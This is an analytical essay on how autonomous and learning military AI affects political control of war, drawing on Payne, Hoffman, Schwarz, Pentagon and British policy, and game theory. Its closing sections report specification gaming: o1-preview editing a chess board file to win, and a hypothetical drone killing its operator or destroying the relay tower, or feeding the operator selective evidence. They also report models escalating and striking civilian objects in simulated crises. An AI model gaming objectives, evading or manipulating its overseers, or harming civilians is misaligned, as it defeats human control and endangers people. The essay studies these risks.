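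A machine that serves its government faithfully could then aim at what leaders wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it calculates they will want later. Payne thinks these could differ a great deal, with serious consequences for whom the machine attacks and how. Rules of engagement do not solve the problem, because they may no longer match what a society wants by the time forces carry them out. In the Carnegie Council interview, he described uploading the rules, sending the machine into battle, and meanwhile changing your mind. If the machine is a drone with a working radio link, a new message may be enough to correct it. Correction is much harder when the enemy is jamming the link, or when leaders feel that the war has gone wrong but cannot yet say what they want instead.

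Payne adds that a machine has none of the motives that shape human strategy. People hate losing what they have more than they enjoy gaining something new, so they tend to fight harder in defence, as Clausewitz also noticed. A machine without this aversion to loss may attack where a human commander would have held back, and an enemy may read far more hostility into the attack than the government intended. Leaders acted in confusion and fear during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and Payne thinks this emotion was not simply a weakness. He also sees advantages in machines, including freedom from groupthink and excessive optimism.

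Most of this concerns autonomy and would also apply to a frozen model, but learning makes it harder to deal with. Payne sees the main danger as the gap between how a machine solves a problem and how the people who set the problem would have solved it with the same speed and precision. Officers can study that gap in a frozen system and allow for it, but in a system that learns in operation, the gap may have changed since they last looked.

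Frank Hoffman's *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* starts from Clausewitz's "trinity" of passion, chance and reason, the three forces that drive any war. Clausewitz linked them mainly with the people, the army and the government, respectively, and placed policy under reason. The relationship between the forces is never fixed. Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the US National Defense University, asks whether very fast decisions would leave political direction delegated, weakened or absent. He warns that political subordination may degrade if "self-learning robots act independently". His list of new sources of friction in battle includes machines that adapt in ways inconsistent with their commanders' intent.

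He also worries that if robots replace soldiers, the public may pay less attention, and cabinets may find it easier to start minor wars and keep them going. This would give leaders more freedom and citizens less influence over them. It could make a war less legitimate without weakening the government's control over its forces.

Hoffman nonetheless concludes that war will remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code and field the machines. This is too general to settle the matter, because people did all three for the battery at the power station and still nobody chose where the wreckage would fall. He is less confident in the later *Squaring Clausewitz’s Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In its abstract, he expects AI to bring a new source of rational calculation into war, which some decades from now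 may deserve a place beside the three original elements of the trinity. If he is right, governments would share with AI the rational part of the trinity, which had been theirs.

### How the system changes the people who use it

Schwarz, who teaches at Queen Mary University of London, thinks that working inside a fast digital system changes a person's judgement, whereas the writers above mostly assume that leaders and officers keep their judgement but lose the chance to apply it. She rejects the common view that technology is a neutral tool that serves whatever purpose its user has. In her view, the person becomes one of the system's elements, and the system shapes what they notice, how long they deliberate and which options they think they have.

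The US Army's ATLAS programme, one of her examples, aims to let armoured vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. Its software lists objects of interest, and the operator decides which of them to attack. The operator makes a real choice, but only among the objects the software has selected. Because the task on the screen is to choose targets, an officer who wonders whether to fire at all has to consider that question separately, usually within seconds.

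Schwarz describes three limits on the human in this position. People under time pressure rely on quick, automatic thinking and tend to trust the computer. They rarely know what data produced a recommendation. The machine also works too fast for them to deliberate. She accepts that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the tendency to defer to it, but adds that AI needs frequent software updates, which can prevent operators from learning reliably how it behaves. Learning in operation would make that problem worse. If a battery had fired at eight kilometres for months and then learned to fire at a different distance, its crew would still expect it to fire at eight.

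She draws on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1960 Wiener pointed out that people who can change a machine's course also need enough information to see when they should. The officer supervising the battery lacked that information, and so had a stop switch but no reason to use it.

Schwarz's larger claim is that people who hand over hard moral choices will lose the ability to make them. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a similar gradual erosion in public debate as computational reasoning has spread through more areas of life. The evidence for the earlier steps in her argument is fairly good, because many experiments have found that people defer to computers. The loss of moral skill is more of a prediction. To test it, researchers would need to follow officers who use such systems for years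 and compare their judgement with that of colleagues who don't. Even if operators did lose this skill, ministers would not necessarily lose it too, because they seldom use the systems themselves.

### Losing authority by reasonable steps

Political leaders could also lose control gradually, through decisions that don't look like giving it up. Suppose the ministry first lets the battery suggest shots and has the crew approve each one. The crew approves nearly all of them, so after a year the ministry stops requiring approval for shots at small drones. It lets the battery learn, because the enemy keeps changing its decoys. It links the country's batteries so that they can share out missiles, and later it cuts the crews' training in manual fire, which they no longer use. A sensible minister could defend every step, since each saves lives or money.

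Suppose the linked batteries stop 95 of every 100 drones. In the first year, crews working by hand would stop 80, so switching off the automation would let 15 more through. Five years later, most of the experienced crews have gone and people working by hand would stop only 30, so switching it off would let 65 more through. A minister who disliked what the system had learned could have accepted the extra risk of overruling it in the first year, but probably not in the sixth. The minister's legal power is the same and the system has done nothing to resist, but using that power would now weaken the defence much more.

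Payne expects something like this to happen from the bottom up. Tactical decisions that armies give to machines "pile up", he told the Carnegie Council, until a system might combine them into a campaign and call up reserves by itself. He thinks there must be a point somewhere below the level of strategy at which people take over, but admits it is unclear where. He expected strategy to remain partly under human control for the rest of his life, since it depends on what an enemy intends and what one's own side really wants.

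Leaders may not be able to rely on that boundary either. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of research on AI's growing role in the decision to go to war. If ministers consult one system about whether to fight and another about how, they may have little independent basis for questioning the advice of either system.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who heads the technology centre at the French research institute Ifri, gives the fullest recent account of this gradual loss in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026). She argues that people gradually lose skills when machines take them over, as studies of regular users of satellite navigation suggest, and that people who approve targets in a hurry end up with little more than a veto. During the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, forces hit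 more than 900 targets in twelve hours with the help of Maven Smart System, an American targeting program. On the first day they also bombed a primary school in Minab, killing 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged.

De Roucy-Rochegonde sees Minab as a case of trust in the machine replacing checks on the real world. That may be right, but armies bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated files long before AI, and nothing suggests that the software learned anything during the campaign. The case is better evidence that speed leaves little time for checking than that commanders had become dependent on the software.

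Dependence on suppliers is easier to document. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. In de Roucy-Rochegonde's view, a private firm had in effect exercised a veto over how a state could use a military capability. The designation also shows that a government can retaliate against a supplier, though smaller states have fewer ways to do so. Payne compares them to drivers who lease a car and never open the bonnet, because they buy a sealed system that is only as good as its last upgrade and depend on the seller for the next one.

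The weak point of the gradual argument is that leaders could stop at any step, or go back. Armed forces sometimes reverse a dependence. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A ministry could make its crews fight with the automation switched off for a week each year and measure how many drones got through. If that number kept rising, the ministry would know, while it could still act, that its power to refuse was shrinking.

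### The reply that AI remains a tool

Compagnoni's essay responds to Baptiste Alloui-Cros's *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2022), which argues that AI changes how people fight but leaves war a human activity. Alloui-Cros points out that landmines have long killed without anyone's intervention, and that nuclear weapons made human judgement more important by raising the stakes. He thinks that machines cannot settle ethical or political questions, and that "we always have a choice" about how to use them.

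His most useful evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, combined familiar principles in ways that no one had tried. Leading players studied its games, adopted some of its ideas and, he argues, now play better. People can therefore learn to understand and use a method that a machine found first. He also cites a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs using chess programs beat grandmasters who also had programs. Contrary to what Schwarz fears, working with the machine seems to have sharpened these players' judgement.

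However, chess players can study a machine's game at leisure after it has finished, with no lives at risk. Alloui-Cros's conclusion that war keeps its nature also depends on people remaining in control and being able to accept or refuse what the machine proposes. That condition fits an adviser, but the battery began to fire later without proposing the change. He also concedes that making AI more flexible reduces human control and increases the chance of failure. His case is therefore strong for systems that recommend and much weaker for systems that learn and act. A force could make a system that learns and acts more like one that recommends by running a learning copy beside a frozen model, because each change would then reach an officer as a proposal.

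The critics' complaint is about the choices made after the battery is switched on. Leaders always have a choice in the sense that somebody decided to buy it and switch it on, but a person can choose to start a process without choosing everything that results from it.

### Human armies also surprise their governments

Human officers have departed further from their government's policy in war than any learning machine has so far. On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, blew up a piece of the track, blamed Chinese saboteurs and began to occupy the region. The cabinet in Tokyo tried to contain the fighting, but the officers ignored it, and the cabinet fell that December.

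The argument's premises apply to armies as well as machines, which is a problem for it. Armies also learn, and they find methods their governments never considered, some of which have large political effects. If that were enough to show a loss of political control, no government with an army would have full control of it. Peter Feaver accepts roughly this conclusion in his account of civilians and soldiers, and Payne agrees that the problem of principals and agents runs through all social affairs. The claim worth testing is that a learning machine weakens control more than a human force doing the same job.

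Payne thinks delegation weakens political control, and told the Carnegie Council that AI puts the problem "on steroids". A minister can imagine how a general will react, because both are human, and can learn over time whether to trust him. A minister has much less basis for predicting or trusting a machine, which also acts faster. However, a machine has no territorial ambitions of its own, unlike the Japanese officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 without their government's approval. Nobody yet has the data to settle the comparison, such as how often learned behaviour surprises commanders, how much harm it does and how long they take to notice it.

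The two kinds of surprise also call for different remedies. Tokyo soon knew what its army was doing but lacked the power to reverse it, so better reporting would have helped little. Better reporting would have solved most of the ministry's problem, because the ministry could have reset the battery within minutes if it had known there was anything to reset. But after relying on its linked batteries for several years, the ministry might learn of a change at once and still not dare to undo it.

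## The view that speed and competition require wide delegation

Many defence officials would grant that a government gives something up when it lets machines choose how to fight, but they argue that it may lose more by refusing, because close cabinet supervision of air defences would matter little if the enemy took the capital.

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes one of them, the Saker Scout, which searches for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Jamming is often heaviest where an army most needs such drones. If a person had to approve every strike at the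 moment it was made, the army could not use them this way there.

People can also be too slow. When the radar at the power station detects a drone eight kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, the crew has 160 seconds before it arrives. If an officer takes ten seconds to check each drone and approve a shot, he can deal with at most 16 in that time. If the enemy sends 40 at once, at least 24 get through.

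Enemies also change their methods, as the one attacking the power station did when it sent decoys. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, has said Ukraine shows the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". UK Defence Journal reports that Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, argued in a speech that Russia was learning from the war in Ukraine and passing its lessons to others, including Iran.

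The appeal to survival is strongest for a country in Ukraine's position. A government fighting a limited war may care as much about how it wins as about whether it wins. In March 1951, during the Korean War, General MacArthur wrote to a Republican congressman that there was "no substitute for victory". President Truman, who was trying to keep the war limited, disagreed.

### The American targeting doctrine

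In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News disclosed the unannounced change in June. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as one "in which a human initiates actions" and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of rivals may require "completely autonomous systems".

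They also warn commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. They write that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the armed forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they supply none themselves. A commander remains responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools he uses.

When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the assurance is not binding in future, and it does not specify which decisions count as critical. Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement, still governed autonomous weapons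 in June, although a presidential memorandum that month had given the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. The public will find it hard to follow the change, because the only targeting doctrine now publicly available dates from 2018.

### The British debate

Carns made the competitive argument more openly. "I always say there must be a human in the loop," he told the Financial Times in May 2026, but he wanted to be able to take the human out when required "because our adversaries won't care". Some British officials would make human involvement in choosing targets optional.

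British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no weapons operating without such involvement and did not intend to develop any. Carns insisted that his view was consistent with this policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He has a point, because the policy does not require a person to approve each target. But making human involvement optional would go further than using those missiles does.

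His words "when required" don't specify who decides when that is. Eisenhower settled this for his nuclear commanders in advance and in writing. A British minister could do the same for an air-defence battery, for example by allowing it to fire on its own at anything in a given block of sky during a raid. Without such an order, whoever had access to the switch would decide.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has moved in the same direction. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters. According to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал*, a Bulgarian report on his interview with the *Guardian*, he now thinks that AI can apply a moral framework that people have designed and can correct, while a human supervises without approving each attack. Omand attributes his change of mind to both generative AI and faster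 warfare. Faster warfare makes such a machine more useful, but only the progress in AI bears on whether it can tell civilians from fighters.

By September, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary of the summer, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, find the new government at least as keen on military AI as the last one. Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to add mandatory testing and to be open about how it uses the technology.

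### Autonomous Warfare Command

In the United States, the army, navy and other services recruit people and buy equipment, while combatant commands run operations. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would do some of both for drones and robots. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have "service-like authorities", meaning control over people, money and purchasing as well as forces in operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Special Operations Command already has a similar mix of powers.

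In April Hegseth promised only a "sub-unified" command, which would sit inside an existing one, according to Inside Government Contracts. The Pentagon was then asking for about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had previously received about $226 million. In June the Senate's defence committee went further and put a four-star command into its draft of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

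The command does not exist yet. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that its start-up money was to come from a bill that might not pass. A memo of 30 November from the two officials preparing the command sets 1 October 2027 as its start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials plan to discuss the proposed authorities with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that they may not get the legislation they want.

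If Congress does not act, they write, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could then give the project some powers without a new vote, though creating a new combatant command would still require legislation. Congress is one of the bodies through which Americans control their armed forces, so this fallback would speed up the project but weaken political control to some degree. The announcements also leave open whether the command could authorise attacks without human approval, and who would approve changes to the software of a weapon already in service.

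Hegseth intends to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat, and then expand the ones that do well, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat will quickly show whether a drone survives jamming, but a ministry that relies on combat to learn how a weapon behaves near civilians exposes them to it before knowing how it will behave.

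### Admiral Bradley's caution

Some of the strongest reservations come from an officer who favours adopting AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, told lawmakers in April 2026 that his forces were integrating AI and autonomy "at every level" (Nextgov, *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy 'at every level,' commander says*, 2026). At a conference in Tampa the next month, he called for a "reality check" and said that very few weapons on today's battlefields, if any, used "true AI at the edge", meaning on the weapon itself (Breaking Defense, *'Have to be very careful'*, 2026). He added that machines "can't be held accountable".

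White and Schogol's *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* (2026) reports that Bradley compared AI to the first sling, whose user needed confidence that the stone would hit the intended target. He promised that a human would always be in the loop when his forces deliver violence. But AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that he can also imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided people are confident that it will strike only where they intend.

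A Pentagon official responding to Bradley's remarks stressed tools that help troops find targets faster and so speed up strikes. Hegseth has also put more weight on speed than Bradley has. Both men want the technology, but Bradley wants confidence in a weapon before anyone uses it to kill, and his command tests its AI tools before deploying them. The sling comparison suits an autonomous weapon with a frozen model, which testers can try out many times. It suits a learning weapon less well, because that weapon's behavior can change with use after testing.

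### Where seconds count

The case for delegation is strongest in missile and drone defence. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself since about 1980, because a sailor could not aim and approve each burst in time. Political leaders can still decide in advance where such a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. In the invented battery, learning made the shortage of time worse. A drone two kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds, and once the battery had learned to wait for its cameras, an officer could check only four drones instead of 16 before they struck.

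A planned strike on a bridge or a headquarters allows more time, because the target doesn't move and staff may have days to study it. A surprise attack may have to hit hundreds of targets within hours, but staff can check most of the list beforehand. Greater speed mainly lets a force hit more targets per day. That can be a real advantage, but commanders can choose to give up some of it. A missile launcher that fires and drives away within minutes falls between the two, and a person may still have time to approve a strike on it if the communications link works.

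Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, a set of linked systems meant to help its forces make and carry out targeting decisions faster, according to POST, the research office of the British parliament. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) asks developers to "assume automation" and design for operations at machine speed, with audit trails that nobody can alter. A study of British targeting, summarised by UK Defence Journal, warns that a goal of a set number of targets in a set time may make a force more lethal while displacing the human judgement it needs to win.

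Jamming can affect either kind of attack, but it does not always force an army to let drones choose their targets. An operator can pick the target before the link fails and let the drone fly the final approach alone. Both armies in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin glass fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the fibre limits their range and can snag. A drone that has lost contact can fly home or crash harmlessly. An army that uses these alternatives will make fewer successful strikes, and it may reasonably reject them when attacking tanks in open country.

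Autonomy under jamming also has political risks. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility instead struck one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed a theory that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming. If so, jamming increased the danger of autonomy, even though it is also a reason for giving drones autonomy.

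### How fast a system must adapt

A drone with a frozen model can fly without a link, and a battery with one can fire within seconds. Speed and jamming are therefore reasons for autonomy, and they say little about learning in operation. The case for that depends on how fast the enemy changes. If people can retrain a model before the enemy's next change,

share of time out of date = retraining time ÷ time between enemy changes

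If the enemy introduces a new trick every 30 days and people need three days to collect data, retrain, test and reload a frozen model, the model is out of date one day in ten. If they could do the work overnight, as the X-62A team often did with its software, the model would be out of date one day in 30. If the enemy changed every two days and retraining took three, the model would always be out of date, and learning in operation would be much more attractive.

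The battery took a week to adjust to the decoys, and people could have done it faster. Once the crew found foam wreckage in the fields, their commander could have ordered "weapons tight" over the radio that afternoon, and somebody might have asked where the wreckage would fall from then on. Hegseth's plans also rely on people to adapt systems quickly, by bringing together operators, engineers and companies.

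The case for letting a system learn by itself is stronger for a jammer, because an enemy radar may change its signal several times during one flight, and for an underwater drone that spends weeks out of contact. Advocates can add that enemies may speed up everywhere, and that a force cannot invent a safe learning system in the middle of a war. That is a good reason to develop such systems now and run them beside frozen models, but a weaker reason to let them control weapons before anyone has shown that retraining is too slow.

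### Restraint as a two-player choice

The competitive argument often rests on what rivals are expected to do. Britain's 2025 strategic defence review predicted that competitors would probably not keep to common ethical standards, as The Conversation's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025) reports. The United States declined to support a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, citing the need to stay ahead of China and Russia, according to The Cipher Brief.

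Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep tight limits on military AI or delegate widely, and score the result from 0, the worst, to 4, the best. State A's score comes first:

| | B keeps limits | B delegates widely |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates widely | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its limits, A scores 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. If B delegates, A scores 2 by delegating and 0 by keeping its limits. A therefore delegates in either case, and so does B. Each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept their limits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

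These scores leave out any loss of control over one's own forces. Suppose that delegating lowers a government's score by 1.5 points because of accidents, unwanted escalation and choices its ministers never made. A now scores 2.5 if it alone delegates and 0.5 if both do. It does better to keep its limits if B does, and to delegate if B delegates. If the reduction were more than 2 points, A would do better to keep its limits whatever B did. A government therefore cannot decide how much to delegate by considering competition alone. It also has to judge how much control it would lose, which is the question the critics of delegation raised.

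A rival's intentions matter only when the cost is between 1 and 2. Below 1, a state would delegate even against a scrupulous rival, so Carns's remark about adversaries would not strengthen the case for delegation. If the remark does strengthen it, reassurance from the rival could change the state's decision. Governments can also decide weapon by weapon, for example by delegating missile defence while keeping people in charge of planned strikes.

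Mutual restraint would last only if each state could check whether the other was keeping its limits. States could count missile silos by satellite during the Cold War, but satellite images cannot show whether a drone needs an operator's approval, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. Under the scores in the table, a state that cheats does one point a year better than under mutual restraint until its rival notices and responds, and one point a year worse after that. If its leaders look ten years ahead, they gain from cheating only if it stays secret for more than five. A software change could easily stay hidden that long in peacetime.

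Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer, told a UK Parliament committee that automated financial trades take place in 0.004 seconds and that markets have a "speed bump" to guard against error. A stock exchange can impose a delay on all its traders, but rival armies would have to agree on one, and each would want proof that the other was complying. States might do better to limit things that outsiders can observe, such as how many armed drones they keep near a border.

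States need less proof of each other's restraint when they see little to gain by cheating. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, but neither leader had much reason to want a machine to make that decision.

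## Can a political purpose be written as an objective?

However much a government delegates to a machine, it must first specify what the machine should achieve. A cabinet might want to make an invader withdraw without widening the war. The interceptor battery at the power station could not work towards that aim. It needed a score, and its engineers wrote one that counted missiles and hits on the plant. If turning a political purpose into a score always loses something important, machines could follow a government's instructions perfectly and still not achieve its purpose.

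### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of a blurred object in a photograph. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. An army that relies more on AI would then depend more on people.

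Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, uses the example of an umbrella. A program can forecast the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it. In the battery's rule for firing early, *p* × *V* > *c*, the chance that a track was a real weapon (*p*) was a prediction, while the values of the plant (*V*) and of an interceptor (*c*) were judgments.

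The ministry could have added another judgment, *H*, for the harm to residents that an early shot avoids:

*p* × *V* + *H* > *c*

After the week of decoys, *p* was one in ten. With *V* equal to five interceptors, *p* × *V* was half an interceptor, so the battery would have kept firing early if *H* had been worth more than half an interceptor. Radar cannot measure *H*, and setting its value is as much a political choice as setting the penalty weight for wrongful engagements.

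A political purpose is much harder to write as an objective than some other military goals. Suppose an army wants to predict which of its trucks will break down. It has thousands of repair records, it finds out within days whether a prediction was right, and ministers agree that fewer breakdowns are better. "Fewest breakdowns per thousand kilometres" captures most of what the army wants. Suppose instead that the cabinet wants a bombing campaign to persuade an enemy government to negotiate. No earlier war is a close match, and the enemy may take months to respond and will hide its reasons. A raid that brings talks closer may also frighten an ally, and ministers may disagree about whether the talks are worth that.

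Such disagreement can make it impossible to write any score. Imagine three ministers choosing between advancing, holding and negotiating. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers holding, then negotiating, then advancing. The third prefers negotiating, then advancing, then holding. By two votes to one, they prefer advancing to holding, holding to negotiating, and negotiating to advancing. No set of scores can match these preferences, because advancing would have to score higher than itself. The French mathematician Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Cabinets get around it by letting a prime minister decide, or by keeping the aim vague enough for everyone to support. A machine with a numerical score cannot use a vague aim, so someone with the authority to settle the disagreement must settle it first.

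### The case that war defeats specification

Lindsay thinks commercial AI succeeds partly because laws, technical standards and shared expectations keep its data reliable and its goals settled, whereas war breaks out where such institutions are weak. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight conditions that suit machine learning, and Lindsay finds that war complicates all of them. One is a clear goal with measurable feedback, but war aims are ambiguous, contested and changing, and armies often end up measuring their own activity instead. Another is that the situation should not change quickly, so AI that speeds up war would undermine one of the conditions it depends on. An enemy also has reason to shift the fighting to places and kinds of target that nobody trained the machine to handle.

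Lindsay expects AI to do best in logistics, administration and other military work that resembles peacetime business, such as keeping trucks running.

He revives an older objection from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for automated defence against nuclear missiles. The software would have had to tell warheads from decoys, but nobody could know the features of either before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would be too short for such repairs.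 Parnas also doubted that a proof of the software's correctness would mean much, because nobody could specify what the software had to do.

Learning in operation answers part of this objection. The battery adjusted to decoys that no programmer had described to it, but it had a week to do so. A missile shield that met new decoys in a half-hour war would have little experience to learn from. Learning also does not supply the missing requirements, since the battery only got better at a task that the ministry had described badly.

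Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, arguing that command requires abductive logic, which moves from a few clues to the most likely explanation. An officer who notices an empty village market and suspects an ambush is reasoning this way. Machine learning relies on inductive logic, which generalises from many past cases, and they hold that no amount of data or computing power will turn inductive logic into abductive logic.

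Much of this is now out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne's study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, describes a model that identified a mismatch between what its opponent announced and what it did. The model listed two possible explanations, deception and poor impulse control, and assumed deception. Whatever process produced that inference, it achieved what Hunter and Bowen thought machines could not. Lindsay's doubts about long chains of reasoning and common sense are also out of date. Both works treated general AI as science fiction, and Hunter and Bowen cited a former insider's view that no known research could lead to it. That position is hard to maintain now that a single model can write software, discuss law and plan a campaign.

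The argument about judgment has lasted better, although it needs restating. A prediction of what a minister would choose does not have the minister's authority, even though a good model may predict that choice more accurately than a tired staff officer could. If the model acts on its prediction, the minister may never learn that there was a choice to make.

### Specification gaming

A machine can satisfy an objective as written in a way its author did not want. Researchers call this specification gaming. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. It still scored about 20% higher than the average human player.

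People also game their objectives. American commanders in Vietnam had no moving front line to show whether they were winning, so they counted enemy dead. General William Westmoreland hoped to kill soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The count affected officers' careers, which gave them reason to inflate it and to report dead civilians as fighters. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The army's inspector general later concluded that civilian casualties might have reached 5,000 to 7,000. When the historian Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, only 2% called the body count a valid measure of progress.

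Accurate body counts would have eliminated the false reports, but the objective would still have been wrong. The political purpose was a South Vietnamese government that could survive, and North Vietnam proved willing to bear enormous losses to prevent that. A machine given the same objective and accurate counts would have pursued the wrong aim more efficiently.

The best-known military example of specification gaming is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission for a strike. Engineers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported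 this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

The story is not evidence of how drones behave, but its logic can be checked. Suppose each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids strikes on three of them. The drone scores 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it silences the operator and strikes all ten. A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator makes obedience the better choice, until the drone learns that it can also score 100 by destroying the tower. To learn this, it would need a simulator that let it attack its own side and a scoring rule that awarded points for forbidden strikes. Engineers could easily fix the rule by awarding points only for approved strikes. The drone would then score more by getting more strikes approved, and might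 learn to show the operator only the evidence that favoured a strike.

### Objectives in ordinary language

Language models may let governments set objectives without a numerical score. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" (Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*). In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks, and an AI agent searches all the sensor data for clues. With older systems, programmers had to anticipate such a goal before the operation began.

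An order in ordinary language also draws on background knowledge that a score leaves out. Suppose a language model ran the battery with orders to protect the power station and save missiles where possible. Like that of an officer under mission command, its background knowledge would probably include the fact that governments do not want wreckage to fall on their citizens, even if no one added *H* to a formula.

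The drawback is that the machine now has to interpret the words. Davidovic points out that an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority" over a sector could set its own sub-goals and reorder them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person. She concludes that human judgment has little effect in the parts of targeting where such agents work, and that armies cannot at present justify using them to combine battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake. She also says it is unclear how much armies already use them this way.

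An AI system can follow the wording of an instruction in a way its author didn't intend, just as it can game a score. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told several models to win against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes did so by editing the file that recorded the board position. Military orders are also likely to use the word "win".

### Language models in simulated crises

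Researchers have studied how models interpret broad instructions by making them leaders or advisers in simulated crises. In an influential early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run invented nations for 14 turns. All five escalated, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and violent or nuclear actions occasionally followed. Those models are now obsolete, so the study matters mainly for the work that came after it.

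Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in a total of 90 simulated crises. All three models attacked civilian objects, and they accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a ministry that bought one model instead of another would be making a political choice, perhaps without noticing.

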